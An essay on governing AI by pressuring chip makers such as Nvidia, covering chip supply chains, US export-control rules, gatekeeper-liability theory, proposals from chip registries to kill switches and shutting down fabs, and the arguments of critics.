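# Governing AI compute through pressure on chip makers such as Nvidia, and the limits of that pressure

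## How AI chips reach their users, and which rules bind the seller

Compute governance means steering or restricting artificial intelligence by controlling, monitoring or allocating compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of that power comes from AI chips, processors built for AI work in data centres, and a handful of companies design nearly all of them. The largest is Nvidia, a Nasdaq-listed American company. Since 2022 the US government has used its authority over Nvidia and other American chip designers to limit which countries and companies may have advanced chips, with China as the main target.

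The usual argument for governing AI through hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects, so outsiders can detect large clusters of them, sellers can refuse to supply them, and engineers can count them and measure their power. Only a few companies carry out the key steps of making them. How much a government gains by pressing those companies depends partly on how many owners a chip has after its designer sells it, and partly on what the law allows the government to demand of the designer.

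### From the designer to the renter

Nvidia is a chip vendor that designs and sells chips and pays other companies to make them. To produce a B200, a processor from its Blackwell generation, Nvidia sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) names two foundries, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. Nvidia also buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and hires contractors such as Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble, package and test the product. Most of this work happens in Asia, although Nvidia has begun production in Arizona and Texas.

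Up to this point the chip is in effect Nvidia's. Nvidia can locate it because every contractor works to Nvidia's orders. Nvidia also carries the commercial risk, and it told investors that its commitments for supply and capacity had grown from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

Nvidia makes the first sale to what it calls a direct customer. Its direct customers include server makers, distributors and system integrators, along with some cloud companies and AI developers. Those who buy through them are indirect customers. If a server maker such as the California company Super Micro Computer buys the B200, it owns the chip, builds it into a server and sells the server. Nvidia knows whom it invoiced, and it often knows the intended user too. Its engineers help many of the eventual buyers design their systems, but its knowledge now depends partly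 on what other companies tell it.

Nvidia reports revenue by the headquarters of the direct customer, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be somewhere else. On that basis, customers based in the United States accounted for $60.1 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue in the quarter to July 2026, Taiwanese customers for $27.0 billion and Chinese customers for $7.9 billion. The Taiwanese figure is better explained by the server makers based in Taiwan than by AI use there. An earlier set of figures was similarly hard to interpret. NDTV Profit, in *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge From The Very Companies Driving The AI Boom, JPMorgan Says*, reported the bank's finding that customers with Singapore billing addresses rose from 8% to 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the years after US export controls took effect. Nvidia stopped disclosing those figures in July 2025.

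The server's next owner is usually a company that runs data centres. It may be a hyperscaler (a giant cloud or internet company) or a neocloud (a company such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The operator knows exactly where the B200 is, because it supplies the chip's power and cooling.

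The last company in the chain often owns no chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers*. In this arrangement, called remote access, the renter sends its work over a network to a machine in somebody else's building. The operator knows who pays, but not necessarily whom that customer is working for. If the B200 went through a server maker, Nvidia is three contracts away from the people using it.

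Nvidia knows a good deal about where its biggest clusters are, because it sells to a few large customers and takes part in their projects. In the six months to July 2026, the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, three direct customers accounted for 44% of its revenue. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee lease and power payments of up to $105 billion on a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will use Nvidia hardware under 20-year leases. It has also promised certain AI cloud companies to rent a total of $36 billion of capacity on the machines they buy from it, a commitment that shrinks as other customers take up the capacity. Nvidia knows less about servers that go through a distributor or a small cloud company abroad, and those sales matter most for diversion, the movement of lawfully sold chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them.

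### Who supplies the chips

Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power each of the large designers ships, using H100-equivalents to add up different chips. *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on the chips' specifications, and their actual performance can differ.

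Nvidia accounted for an estimated 62.5% of the computing power shipped from April to June 2026, followed by Google at 25.4%, Amazon at 4.6%, AMD at 4.1% and China's Huawei at 3.2%, according to *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* in the *Hindustan Times*. Nvidia's estimated share has not fallen below 58% in any quarter since the start of 2025. The percentages are shares of these five designers' combined total, and Epoch AI attaches wide margins of error to them.

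The same article cites a *New York Times* estimate that Nvidia makes about 90% of the chips in big AI projects. Nvidia's share in the Epoch AI figures is also about 90% if Google and Amazon, which mostly keep their chips in their own data centres and rent them out, are excluded. The 90% figure is arguably better for a government that wants to act through chip sellers, but it leaves out more than a quarter of the computing power, which outsiders use by renting.

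Nvidia's position is weaker in China and in future computing agreements with leading AI developers. In China, it supplied 34% of data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei supplied 28%, counted in units, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nvidia's shipments there had fallen 44% in a year. JPMorgan put Nvidia's share of the future agreements at 39%, compared with more than 80% in 2023–2025.

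Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated than chip design. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Mint's *Nvidia vs. everybody else* (December 2025). It manufactures for both Nvidia and Nvidia's rivals, so a buyer who switches from one American designer to another will usually still get a chip made by TSMC.

### The export rules that bind a US vendor

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. A seller may need an export licence (government permission to ship an item), depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how the recipient will use it. The regulations cover shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Many of the duties apply only when the seller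 has "knowledge", which the regulations define as awareness that something is so or is highly probable. A seller several contracts away from the user can more easily lack this knowledge, so the length of the supply chain affects which duties apply.

A licence requirement still allows sales that BIS approves. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, which can change while the requirement stays. Applicants should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, but they have a real chance of approval under case-by-case review. BIS can also attach conditions, such as the inspection in the United States that Nvidia's H200 chips must pass before they go to approved Chinese customers.

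Whether a chip falls under these rules depends above all on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000 (2,000 times 8), roughly that of an H100. Multiplying by bit length makes the score hard to manipulate. Chips usually perform about half as many operations per second when the bit length doubles, so the score stays about the same whichever number format the vendor quotes. For a group of chips, BIS adds the scores and calls the sum aggregate TPP.

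A chip's usefulness for AI depends on more than its TPP, so BIS also considers performance density (processing performance relative to the chip's area), the speed of the connections between chips (interconnect bandwidth) and the speed at which a chip can read its memory (memory bandwidth). Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, had modest processing performance but fast memory. In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on it and on any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

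The buyer's identity can matter as much as the destination. Since November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies wherever the company itself is located, so a sale to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing firm needs a licence. Exporters came to doubt whether the requirement was still in force, because a rule that BIS later declined to enforce had moved it to a different section of the regulations. BIS confirmed in mid-2026 that it was, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Sellers may still need a licence to supply a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners, depending on who uses the chips. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports BIS's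 position that the existing rules already cover exports on behalf of a Chinese-headquartered company, including cases where that company is the only remote user of a data centre or takes more than half of its compute.

The foreign direct product rule can apply US export law to a B200 made in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States. The rule covers a foreign-made item if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The version for advanced computing adds conditions about where the item or its user is. Since leading foundries depend on American design software and manufacturing equipment, the rule lets Washington claim jurisdiction over advanced chips made almost anywhere, including those designed by non-American companies. In May 2025, BIS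 went as far as warning companies that merely using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked a breach of US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

BIS also keeps lists of companies that sellers may not supply without a licence, the best known being the Entity List. Reuters reports in *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* that in November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on a trade blacklist together with its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries. US authorities had by then spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia had, by its own account, stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier, in June 2025. A listed company can also get around the restrictions by trading through an affiliate.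 BIS issued a rule to extend its lists to certain affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026.

The quickest way for BIS to restrict a company's sales is to send it a letter saying that it needs a licence for particular products, customers or destinations. The requirement binds that company without any published rule. Nvidia received such a notice in July 2023 about sales of some A100 and H100 products to certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East. It received another on 9 April 2025, covering the H20. Nvidia (2025) reported that it then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase obligations, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 orders that quarter.

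### What a listed company must file

Investors learned the cost of that letter because Nvidia is a listed company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the US agency that enforces the laws on the sale and trading of shares, and it is mainly concerned that investors get honest information. Listed companies must file an annual report (Form 10-K) with audited accounts and a description of the business, its legal proceedings and its main risks. They must also file a shorter report each quarter (Form 10-Q) and a current report (Form 8-K) soon after certain important events. Nvidia's filings discuss export controls at length as a risk to its revenue. Information broadly belongs in these filings if a reasonable investor would want to know it, which may or may not be true of where a given chip ended up.

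### The chip rules by date

The main US decisions on AI chips since 2022 are these:

- October 2022: BIS imposes sweeping licence requirements on advanced chips for China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the thresholds to catch chips designed to fall just below them, and adds more countries and Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.
- January 2025: the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement due to take effect in May.
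- May 2025: the Trump administration announces, two days before the rule takes effect, that it will not enforce it.
- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar or weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- November 2026: BIS issues a rule that rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, restricts remote access by Chinese companies and adds licence requirements for five countries.

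The AI Diffusion Rule remained law but was not enforced during the eighteen months between the May 2025 announcement and the November 2026 rule. The administration had set it aside by press release, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) described it as still unrepealed and unenforced. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide the press release's legal standing. Meanwhile, data centres in Singapore and nearby countries could buy advanced chips without a licence, and Chinese companies could rent them there. Reuters attributes part of the region's growth in capacity to this gap in enforcement.

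### Denial and oversight

Pressure on chip sellers can serve two aims. The first is to deny advanced compute to a rival state and the companies based there. All six decisions in the list above tighten or relax this denial. The second aim is to oversee AI developers everywhere, so that a public authority can see who is training powerful systems and stop dangerous work. Sastry and colleagues discuss several oversight measures, including reports from cloud providers on large training runs, an international registry of chips, and technical controls that would require several parties to consent before a risky training run could start.

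A measure that denies chips to China may do nothing to help regulators oversee AI developers. The headquarters test stops a Chinese firm from buying B200s for a data centre in Malaysia, but it doesn't apply to an American developer training a more capable model in Texas. When Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft for use in Virginia, there is no export, so BIS has no licence to grant or refuse. American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and the leading American developers rent from them, so a regulator who relied on export licences would learn little about those developers. Conversely, a registry could show who owns every large cluster in the participating countries, but it would not deny China any chips unless somebody acted on the entries.

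The aims of denial and oversight can also conflict. A customer whom American sellers refuse will look for another supplier, and Nvidia complains that its exclusion from China has helped its competitors win customers and developers. That may be acceptable for denial, provided the other chips are worse or scarcer, but it weakens oversight because the compute moves to sellers whom Washington cannot question.

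Some provisions could serve both aims. According to WilmerHale, the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports on the products. BIS chose those countries because of the risk of diversion, but a regulator with the other aim could use the same reports to see where American companies are building large clusters abroad.

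## The case for governing AI through a few chip sellers

People who want governments to act through chip sellers disagree about whether to deny access to chips or oversee their use, but most rely on the same argument. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, think tanks and OpenAI, state it most fully. They argue that compute largely determines how capable the leading AI systems are, and that governments can control it more easily than the other things AI developers need.

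### Why compute, and why before a model exists

The evidence that compute matters comes partly from scaling laws, regularities in how AI models improve. As developers spend more compute on training a model, its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts, for example, the next word of a text) tends to follow a power law:

loss = a × (training compute)^−b

Researchers estimate the positive constants a and b from experiments. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. The laws are less reliable for predicting performance on particular tasks, where a model's ability can jump suddenly, but developers have still relied on them. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years.

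Sastry and colleagues expect governments to also regulate how people use finished models, but they think such rules would come too late for the most severe risks. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and thieves or foreign spies could steal a model and run it beyond regulators' reach. A single use might also do great harm, for instance if someone designed a new pathogen and shared the design. Training takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, which gives the authorities a chance to notice a project and stop it.

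### What the four premises mean for a vendor

According to Sastry and colleagues, compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable, and is produced via an extremely concentrated supply chain." These claims are about compute in general, and some apply better to chip vendors than others. A vendor's role also differs somewhat from one claim to the next.

Large AI clusters are detectable because they need so much power and space. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s. Nvidia's eight-chip servers draw 10.2 kilowatts each, so the 2,500 servers need more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, cooling and networking. An owner might still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing. A vendor can know about a large cluster before satellites could detect it, because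 customers often place big orders months or years before delivery. But the vendor will miss a cluster that somebody assembles from many small purchases through distributors.

Compute is excludable because only one user at a time can use a given share of a chip's capacity, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect everyone else. Algorithms aren't excludable in this way, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip vendor has the most power to exclude users before the sale. Nvidia can refuse to ship a B200, but once a server maker owns the chip, that power passes to the server maker and then to the data centre. Nvidia then has only its contracts, the buyer's wish to order again, and any controls built into the chip.

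Compute is easiest to quantify at the vendors. Nvidia knows how many chips of each type it has sold and how powerful they are, so a regulator could require it to report every order above a certain size and then compare the reports with the foundries' output. But some worrying systems need little hardware. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) give the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and was developed using fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. They conclude that rules on compute suit risks from a small number of compute-intensive models.

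The last premise, concentration, has weakened for Nvidia since 2024. Sastry and colleagues, using sources from 2021 to 2023, put its share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%. Its share is under two-thirds in Epoch AI's count, which includes Google's and Amazon's own chips. The four American designers together still account for about 97% of that count, so concentration supports a rule that binds all four much better than it supports pressure on Nvidia alone.

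The supply chain is also slow to expand, because new factories take years and billions of dollars to build. This may make a vendor more willing to cooperate. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can turn away a buyer it has doubts about and sell the same chips to someone else. It therefore loses little revenue by refusing, though it would lose more in a glut.

Sastry and colleagues conclude from these premises that governments could use compute for three purposes: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI, and vendors can help by sharing their sales records. Allocation means changing who gets compute, by subsidy or by refusal. In one of their more ambitious examples, one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and release them gradually from a reserve. The reserve might decide every six months how much of each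 order to fill, and hold back half if AI was advancing too fast for society to adapt. Enforcement means responding to broken rules, for example by cutting off a developer's supply of chips. Vendors might also design chips that can exchange data quickly with only a limited number of others, which would make them poorly suited to a giant training cluster.

The paper presents all this as options, and its authors differ on which, if any, they would adopt. They warn that badly designed versions could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. They describe controls built into chips as highly speculative.

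### Gatekeeper liability

The four premises suggest that a government could get results by pressuring a chip vendor, but they don't explain why the law should hold a company responsible for what its customers do. An older legal theory, unrelated to chips, addresses that question.

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should impose gatekeeper liability, which penalises private parties who neither commit misconduct nor mainly profit from it, but who can disrupt it by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The classic case is an accountant who can refuse to sign false accounts, because the company cannot easily sell shares without the signature. By threatening a small number of accountants with penalties, the state gets them to do much of the policing and doesn't have to catch every fraudster itself.

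Kraakman thought that requiring gatekeepers to prevent misconduct was sensible only under four conditions, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it directly. Second, gatekeepers must lack enough private reason to stop it. Third, they must be able to prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have in the market. Fourth, the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the costs to innocent third parties. He developed the theory for lawyers and accountants, but each condition can be checked for Nvidia.

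Direct penalties work poorly against a Chinese buyer, or against a shell company in a third country that can close before investigators reach it. American courts can fine Nvidia far more easily. The argument for putting pressure on the seller therefore seems to hold when the aim is to deny chips to such buyers. It is weaker for overseeing American AI developers, because regulators can penalise them directly.

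Nvidia's private incentives are mixed. It earns revenue from a sale whether or not the chips later go to a forbidden buyer. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics cannot justify broadly shielding online platforms from liability, given that platforms can profit from bad actors and could use automated monitoring to prevent harm. The point about profit also applies to chip sellers. But Nvidia has a reputation in Washington to protect, and by its own account it dropped Megaspeed well before the blacklisting. US authorities were already investigating by then, so it's hard to say whether Nvidia acted on its own initiative or because of pressure.

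The case for pressing Nvidia depends most on whether buyers have alternatives. Outside China, a buyer whom Nvidia refuses can try AMD, but AMD must follow the same export rules. Inside China, Huawei already supplies almost as many data-centre AI chips as Nvidia, and US law constrains Huawei much less. Pressing Nvidia is therefore a good way to control who gets the most advanced chips in most of the world, but it does little to restrict Chinese buyers who can make do with Chinese hardware.

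Nvidia can easily check the large customers it works with, but checking a buyer three contracts away is much harder. According to Zittrain, Kraakman distinguished three roles: bouncers, who turn away people known to be bad; whistleblowers, who alert the authorities; and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to watch over them. Nvidia already acts as a bouncer when it refuses companies on BIS's lists. A duty to report suspicious orders would make it a whistleblower. It could be a chaperone only for the customers it works with closely, most of whom don't worry BIS.

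Traditional gatekeepers such as auditors are weak partly because the companies they police pay them and can replace them. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) describes how American regulators have turned to companies with more power over those they watch. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, ordered Google to require privacy safeguards in its contracts with service providers. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department require BP to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms. Such a company must write a right of inspection into its contracts and punish violations. Its main sanction is to stop doing business with the offender, which can ruin a small firm.

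Van Loo's enforcers are usually customers of the firms they police, whereas Nvidia is a supplier. Nvidia still has similar power over a cloud company as long as the company needs Nvidia's chips more than Nvidia needs its orders. This describes a small neocloud in Southeast Asia fairly well, but not Nvidia's few largest direct customers. By analogy with BP, a regulator could require Nvidia to reserve the right to inspect any data centre that receives its chips, and to cut off buyers who refuse. Van Loo stops short of endorsing the model, partly because private enforcers can end up with unaccountable power.

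The wording of the duty also matters, because a badly worded duty can discourage sellers from checking their buyers. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases that show the problem. In 1991 a court declined to hold the online service CompuServe liable for a defamatory newsletter that a user had uploaded, because CompuServe had no reason to know about it. In 1995 another court held its competitor Prodigy to a stricter standard because Prodigy had tried to screen what its users posted. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. A chip vendor would face the same temptation if careful checks mainly gave it knowledge that could later be used to convict it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses one remedy, which is to make gatekeepers act at a lower threshold and pass what they learn to a single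 regulator, so that they gain less from staying ignorant. For Nvidia, this would mean reporting doubts about a buyer well before it was sure of anything.

### From a registry to a shutdown

Supporters of compute governance have proposed measures ranging from those that need little more than a chip company's cooperation to those that would put the company out of business.

A chip registry is among the most modest proposals. In the version Sastry and colleagues describe, producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of an advanced chip to a shared ledger. Each chip carries a unique identifier, perhaps a physical fingerprint that is hard to forge. Inspectors can then check whether the registered owner still has the chip, and hold that owner responsible if it is missing. So few companies can make advanced chips that a rogue factory could not easily evade the registry by making unregistered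 ones.

A year earlier, in an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Lennart Heim, one of the paper's lead authors, suggested a simpler scheme of registering everyone with more than 5,000 chips. He reckoned that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were then using over 1,000 chips for months on end. He thought the scheme might begin voluntarily, with cloud providers as a further point of control. Export controls could give foreign buyers an incentive to comply: "you only get these chips if you follow these rules."

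Nvidia could start a chip registry by itself, recording the first sale of every chip, requiring direct customers to report resales, and refusing further orders from those who didn't. But it cannot bind later owners with whom it has no contract, and customers who disliked the reporting requirement might buy from AMD instead. The US government could partly solve both problems by requiring registration from all American chip designers and making it a condition of export licences. The policy memo *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance* asks the US Commerce Department for chip registration and location checks, along with rewards and protection for whistleblowers, who might report what the registry doesn't record. Inspecting chips in Malaysia or Singapore would still require the host country's consent.

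Plan A goes further. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, published the plan in *AI 2040* in 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that it will happen.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) summarises the plan's rules on chips in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories that make AI chips and companies that buy them must register with the government and accept inspections, and the buyers need further permission to resell the chips. Data centres must also register, and inspectors check that they are secure against cyber-attack. Anyone who trains a model must publish basic facts, such as the size of the training run, and be able to prove that the chips are running the declared code.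 Eventually the chips would contain cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work. Cruder kill switches would be used until that software was ready.

Critics had called such chip rules an Orwellian dystopia. Alexander replies that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and undergo inspections, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Doctors and patients put up with a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and most people never notice the system. Alexander thinks chips would be easier to regulate because they are made in fewer factories, which are owned by bigger companies. The rules might raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power generally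 falls by about 30% a year.

The comparison is quite persuasive about factories and large buyers, but less so further down the chain. American inspectors can visit any American pharmacy, but most advanced chips come from Taiwan and many go to data centres outside the United States. Chips also aren't used up like pills, so a data centre can rent them out for years or resell them. Alexander admits that Plan A has drawbacks the medicine rules don't, chiefly a ban from 2030 on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

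Much of what Plan A would require of vendors may not need a treaty. According to Alexander, the US government already imposed duties of this kind in January 2026 as conditions for selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers had to perform bank-style know-your-customer checks (on who a buyer is and what it will do with the goods), make sure their customers did the same, certify the physical security of the places where the chips would go, and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. These conditions suggest that Washington can get a vendor to accept intrusive duties in exchange for access to a valuable market, but they are little evidence of how well the vendor carries out those duties.

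No vendor can offer the mutual halt alone, since the United States and China would each have to accept that the other could switch off its chips. Rodriguez and Cox outline an agreement that would begin with those two countries and later include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and all could verify what the others were doing. About 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. Inspectors would find it harder to rule out large undeclared clusters than to check the declared sites.

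In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want similar mechanisms for a more drastic purpose. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They propose building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, followed by an internationally coordinated halt that could last for decades. Chip vendors could help build the Off Switch, but only states could agree to use it.

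In 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger proposed dropping most of the monitoring and dismantling the chip supply chain instead. Governments would close the factories that make the most advanced chips, shut down much of the work of their suppliers, and get rid of the AI chips already in data centres. They would compensate the owners and pay well for any unregistered chips handed in. Krueger argues that this needs far less surveillance than watching what everyone does with AI, and that phones and laptops would hardly suffer. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, so a few friendly governments could begin. A lasting ban would need a wider agreement with ways to check compliance, and such a ban gets harder each year as more chips and more capable open-weight models spread.

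Krueger's plan uses the concentration of the supply chain, but it doesn't rely on chip sellers to screen customers. Nvidia can refuse a suspicious customer and stay in business, but it is unlikely to agree to its own closure under this plan. The proposal therefore depends almost entirely on governments, especially the US government, which Krueger regards as the main obstacle.

### What the argument predicts

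If supporters are right about vendors, a vendor under serious pressure should drop doubtful customers, ask more questions about owners and end users, and report more to the authorities, sometimes before anyone orders it to. If Nvidia changes only its public statements, or waits for a specific prohibition each time, it is a worse gatekeeper than the theory requires.

If the pressure works, the excluded buyers should get markedly less compute than they would have had without it. A fall in Nvidia's direct sales would not be enough to show this, because the buyers may get compute elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia refuses to sell a group of Chinese companies chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s. If they obtain the equivalent of 20,000 from smugglers, rent 40,000 abroad and buy 30,000 from Chinese designers, they end up only 10,000 short. The refusal may also have delayed them and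 raised their expenses, which matters in a race but is harder to measure.

Rodriguez and Cox predict more narrowly that a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones. That could be true even if smuggling were common, as long as the open projects had far more chips. The test for oversight is different: whether the authorities' records come to match the large clusters that exist. A registry that achieved this would succeed even if no buyer had lost a single chip.

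## The case against pressing the chip sellers

Some critics of pressure on chip sellers want American companies to sell more chips to China. Others want closer oversight of AI developers but would give the job to cloud companies, and a few fear any authority strong enough to control the world's compute. These critics disagree with one another nearly as much as with the supporters, so a reply to one often doesn't persuade the others.

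### Lost sales and Huawei

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's case to House committees on 1 December 2026. In the text CBS News published as *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, he argued that the United States does best when the world builds its AI data centres on American technology. He said American models and services can then reach more users, and Washington has more say over who gets the most advanced chips. If American companies can't sell in China, he said, Huawei gets "a protected home market" where it can grow, develop its own technical standards and later spread them abroad. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead.

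Huang accepts that national security must set limits on sales, and that America should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. He therefore disagrees with supporters of export controls mostly about where the limits should lie.

*Jensen Huang is a patriot*, a sympathetic article in the newsletter Dossier, calls Huang's strategy "revenue denial." If a Chinese company buys an older Nvidia chip that Washington allows instead of a Chinese alternative, the Chinese designer loses money it could have spent on its next chip, and Nvidia has more to spend on its own. The buyer's engineers also build their software around Nvidia's chips, which makes a later move to Huawei slow and expensive.

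People who don't sell chips have made a related argument. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thought that the Biden administration's controls had worked reasonably well so far, but that they also seemed to have made China invest more heavily in its own chips. He argues that American controls will stop working once China has a leading-edge chip industry, which he considers inevitable, and he expects each new restriction to increase China's incentive to build one. He also notes how quickly the controls grew. Officials began in 2022 with a narrow range of products, an approach they called "small yard, high fence". Buyers found ways around the controls, and within about two years the government had written rules for large data centres worldwide.

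Supporters can reply that Beijing would pay for a domestic chip industry anyway. The Dossier article concedes that the Chinese government already subsidises its chipmakers and pushes buyers towards them. How much the lost Nvidia sales add to that support depends on what limits Huawei's growth. New customers will help Huawei grow if its manufacturers have spare capacity, but if it already sells every chip they can produce, the customers Nvidia refuses will mostly lengthen its waiting list.

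Selling also has a more immediate drawback, because the buyer gets the chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a refusal leaves Chinese companies short of 60,000 H100-equivalents this year, and that the revenue Huawei gains pays for an extra 10,000 in each later year. The companies would make up the shortfall after six years. Someone who expects the most consequential AI systems to appear before 2030 would favor refusing, but someone worried about the balance of power in 2045 might not.

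Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, disagrees with Huang. He thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The ban on equipment could stop Huawei from taking full advantage of a protected market. Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

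Huang's point about leverage is weaker than his point about revenue. Washington can use its authority over American chips only by sometimes blocking their sale, and each time it does, buyers have a reason to look for other suppliers. He has a better case when the aim is oversight, because Washington can't make Huawei register its chips.

### Compute and the highest bidder

Some sceptics argue on economic grounds that who makes the chips matters much less than Huang or his opponents suppose. AI chips are a form of capital, and owners try to put capital where it earns the most. An export ban raises the price of chips in the banned country, much as a tax would, but smugglers and middlemen will supply them as long as the profit covers the risk.

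Data centres can also serve distant customers over a network. If OpenAI will pay twice as much as Chinese companies to use Chinese-made chips, the chips' owners have a strong reason to put them where OpenAI is willing to rent them. Compute would then go to the users who pay most, whoever made the chips, and a country would gain more by finding profitable uses for AI than by controlling chip production.

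The sceptics apply the same reasoning to inferior chips. A chip that uses four times as much electricity for the same work costs no more to power if electricity is a quarter of the price. A country with cheap power could therefore run AI models on chips that American companies would reject. This argument leaves out the price of the chips, and the country would need more of them. The argument is also stronger for running models than for training the largest ones.

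The argument also depends on timing. If AI transforms the world within a couple of years, new chip factories will open too late to matter. If the change is gradual, the technology will spread everywhere before any country can turn a lead in chips into a lasting advantage. This is a good argument against expecting much from factory subsidies, but a weaker one against export controls, which affect who receives the next batch of chips. It also omits the period in between, when a country with ten times as much compute as its rival can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model, and perhaps use them to develop a better one.

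Restrictions that raise the cost of trade without stopping it still have an effect. Western sanctions did not stop Russia from exporting oil, but they forced it to sell at a discount and pay for longer shipping routes. Chips are probably easier to restrict than oil, because few companies can make the best ones or the equipment for producing them.

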